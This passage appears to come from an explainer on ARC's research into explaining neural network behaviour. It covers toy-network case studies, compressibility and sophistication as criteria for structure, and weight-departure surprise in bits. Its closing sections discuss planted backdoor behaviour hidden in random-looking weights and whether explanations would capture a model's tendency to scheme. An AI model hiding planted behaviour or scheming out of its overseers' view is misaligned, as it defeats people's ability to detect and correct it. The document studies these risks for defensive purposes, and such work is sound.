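The next network has four neurons and 32 weights, reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking every region separately would already take too many bits, so ARC shortened the explanation by using approximate symmetries between parts of the network. The resulting accuracy estimate was about as efficient as sampling, and ARC believes it more or less understands the network. The analysis also led to a hand-built version that is right 99.99% of the time.

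ARC has not succeeded with a network that picks out the second-largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. It has 16 neurons and 432 weights, less than a ninth as many weights as a single row of Llama 3 8B's query matrix. The researchers found that one neuron approximately tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest. Others track the largest with a different number excluded, which helps find the second-largest. The researchers used this idea to build a 22-neuron network that is right 99% of the time. But they understood only five of the trained network's neurons, and most of the other eleven have dense connections that they could not analyze the same way. They also could not account for the errors in their approximations. ARC would consider an estimate of the trained network's accuracy that matched sampling a major breakthrough.

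### Why compressibility is a poor criterion

A simpler test based on counting bits is to see how well the weights compress. The Kolmogorov complexity of a file is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million zeros have very low complexity, while a million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits. ARC points out that any strange property of a network lowers its Kolmogorov complexity.

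However, a short program that reproduces a network's weights may not explain what the network does. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's system for board games, learned entirely by playing against itself, so a program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed could reproduce all its weights. Reading that program would not reveal why AlphaZero chooses one move over another. An untrained network is just as compressible if software generated its weights from a seed, even though it has learned nothing.

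High complexity is no better as a sign of structure. A sequence of a million coin flips has the highest complexity possible, yet "a million coin flips" describes everything important about it. Sophistication, which is meant to correct for this, is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes a set in which the object is a typical member. For the coin flips, the set is all sequences of a million flips, so the sophistication is very low. For a trained layer, the set could be all matrices with the same covariances, as in the rainbow model, and the choice of one matrix from that set would be noise that needs no explanation.

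The short program for AlphaZero gets around this definition as well, because it can describe a set that contains only AlphaZero's weights. But running it would repeat all of training. A program with a strict time limit has to contain more of what the network learned in training. ARC's current guess is that a good description of a network's structure would be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before.

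*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) develops a related measure for data called epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract. The same data can therefore look random to one observer and structured to another. Epiplexity doesn't depend on whether the structure is useful for any particular task, so someone analyzing a network for safety would still have to find out which parts of its structure affect what it does.

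### Cheap explanations and changes in behaviour

The most improbable departures from the initial weights are often the easiest to explain. The table gives rough figures for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix compared with independent Gaussian weights at the original scale.

| Departure | Surprise in bits | What explains it |
|---|---|---|
| All weights grow 3.5-fold | 106 million | One number |
| Weight decay shrinks all weights by a third | 3 million | The training settings |
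| One singular value of 2.5, where the bulk ends at 2 | 2,900 | What the network learned in that direction |
| A learned direction of strength 0.9 | None in the spectrum | Same as above |

The scale of the weights is by far the largest departure from the random baseline, but a single number, the variance, accounts for it. Matrix shape needs no extra parameter because the Marchenko–Pastur law already includes the aspect ratio. The first step is to remove both departures by re-estimating the variance and using a control of the same shape.

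The outlier easily passes Hilton's test, because identifying one singular direction among all the large matrices in Llama 3 8B takes at most 20 bits. But its two singular vectors together contain 8,192 numbers, so listing just their signs would take more than the 2,900 bits of surprise. A good explanation would have to derive the directions from something simpler. In the one-step theory of Ba and colleagues, for example, the input direction comes from multiplying each training input by its correct answer and averaging the results.

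A departure from randomness can matter even if it has a simple explanation. If the query and key matrices both grew 3.5-fold and nothing else changed, attention scores would grow about twelvefold, and each head would concentrate on far fewer tokens. Only a test of behaviour, such as undoing the change or deleting the direction, can show whether the departure matters.

The no-coincidence principle is about what a network does, so the most informative surprises are in its behaviour. A perfect copy of a random teacher has weights that look random, but its agreement with the teacher on every input would be extremely unlikely by chance. Similarly, the learned direction of strength 0.9 is not visible in the spectrum but can still dominate the output on certain inputs. An analyst who looked for an explanation only when the weights seemed odd would miss both cases.

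### Behaviour that leaves no visible trace

Cryptographic results imply that a network can have planted behaviour even if its weights look random to every feasible test. The behaviour would have an explanation, as the no-coincidence principle requires, but nobody could find it in the finished weights.

ARC plans to address this problem by watching training. Whenever the model learned a fact, the same fact would be added to the estimator's advice. If the model then made a harmful plan that relied on chemistry unknown to humans, the estimate of catastrophic risk would take that chemistry into account. People would not have to understand the explanation, because an algorithm would use it. ARC expects that it could be as large and as incomprehensible to people as the network itself.

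*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* questions whether such explanations would cover the right things. A model's tendency to scheme may not affect its performance in training, so an explanation of why the model performs well could leave it out. But an explanation of everything that doesn't affect performance would be impossibly long. The method would have to include scheming while leaving out countless irrelevant details, and the paper argues that there is no apparent way to do this. In a later reply, ARC says it has much clearer answers in 2026 than it had a year earlier.

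ARC still has no non-trivial example that it fully understands. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's new executive director splits the plan into two bets. The director considers the first, that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, very likely. The second is that finding explanations for neural networks is not much harder than training them, and the director puts its odds at "less than 50-50". The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes ARC's researchers obsolete, and thinks that if the approach is going to fail, ARC has a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months.
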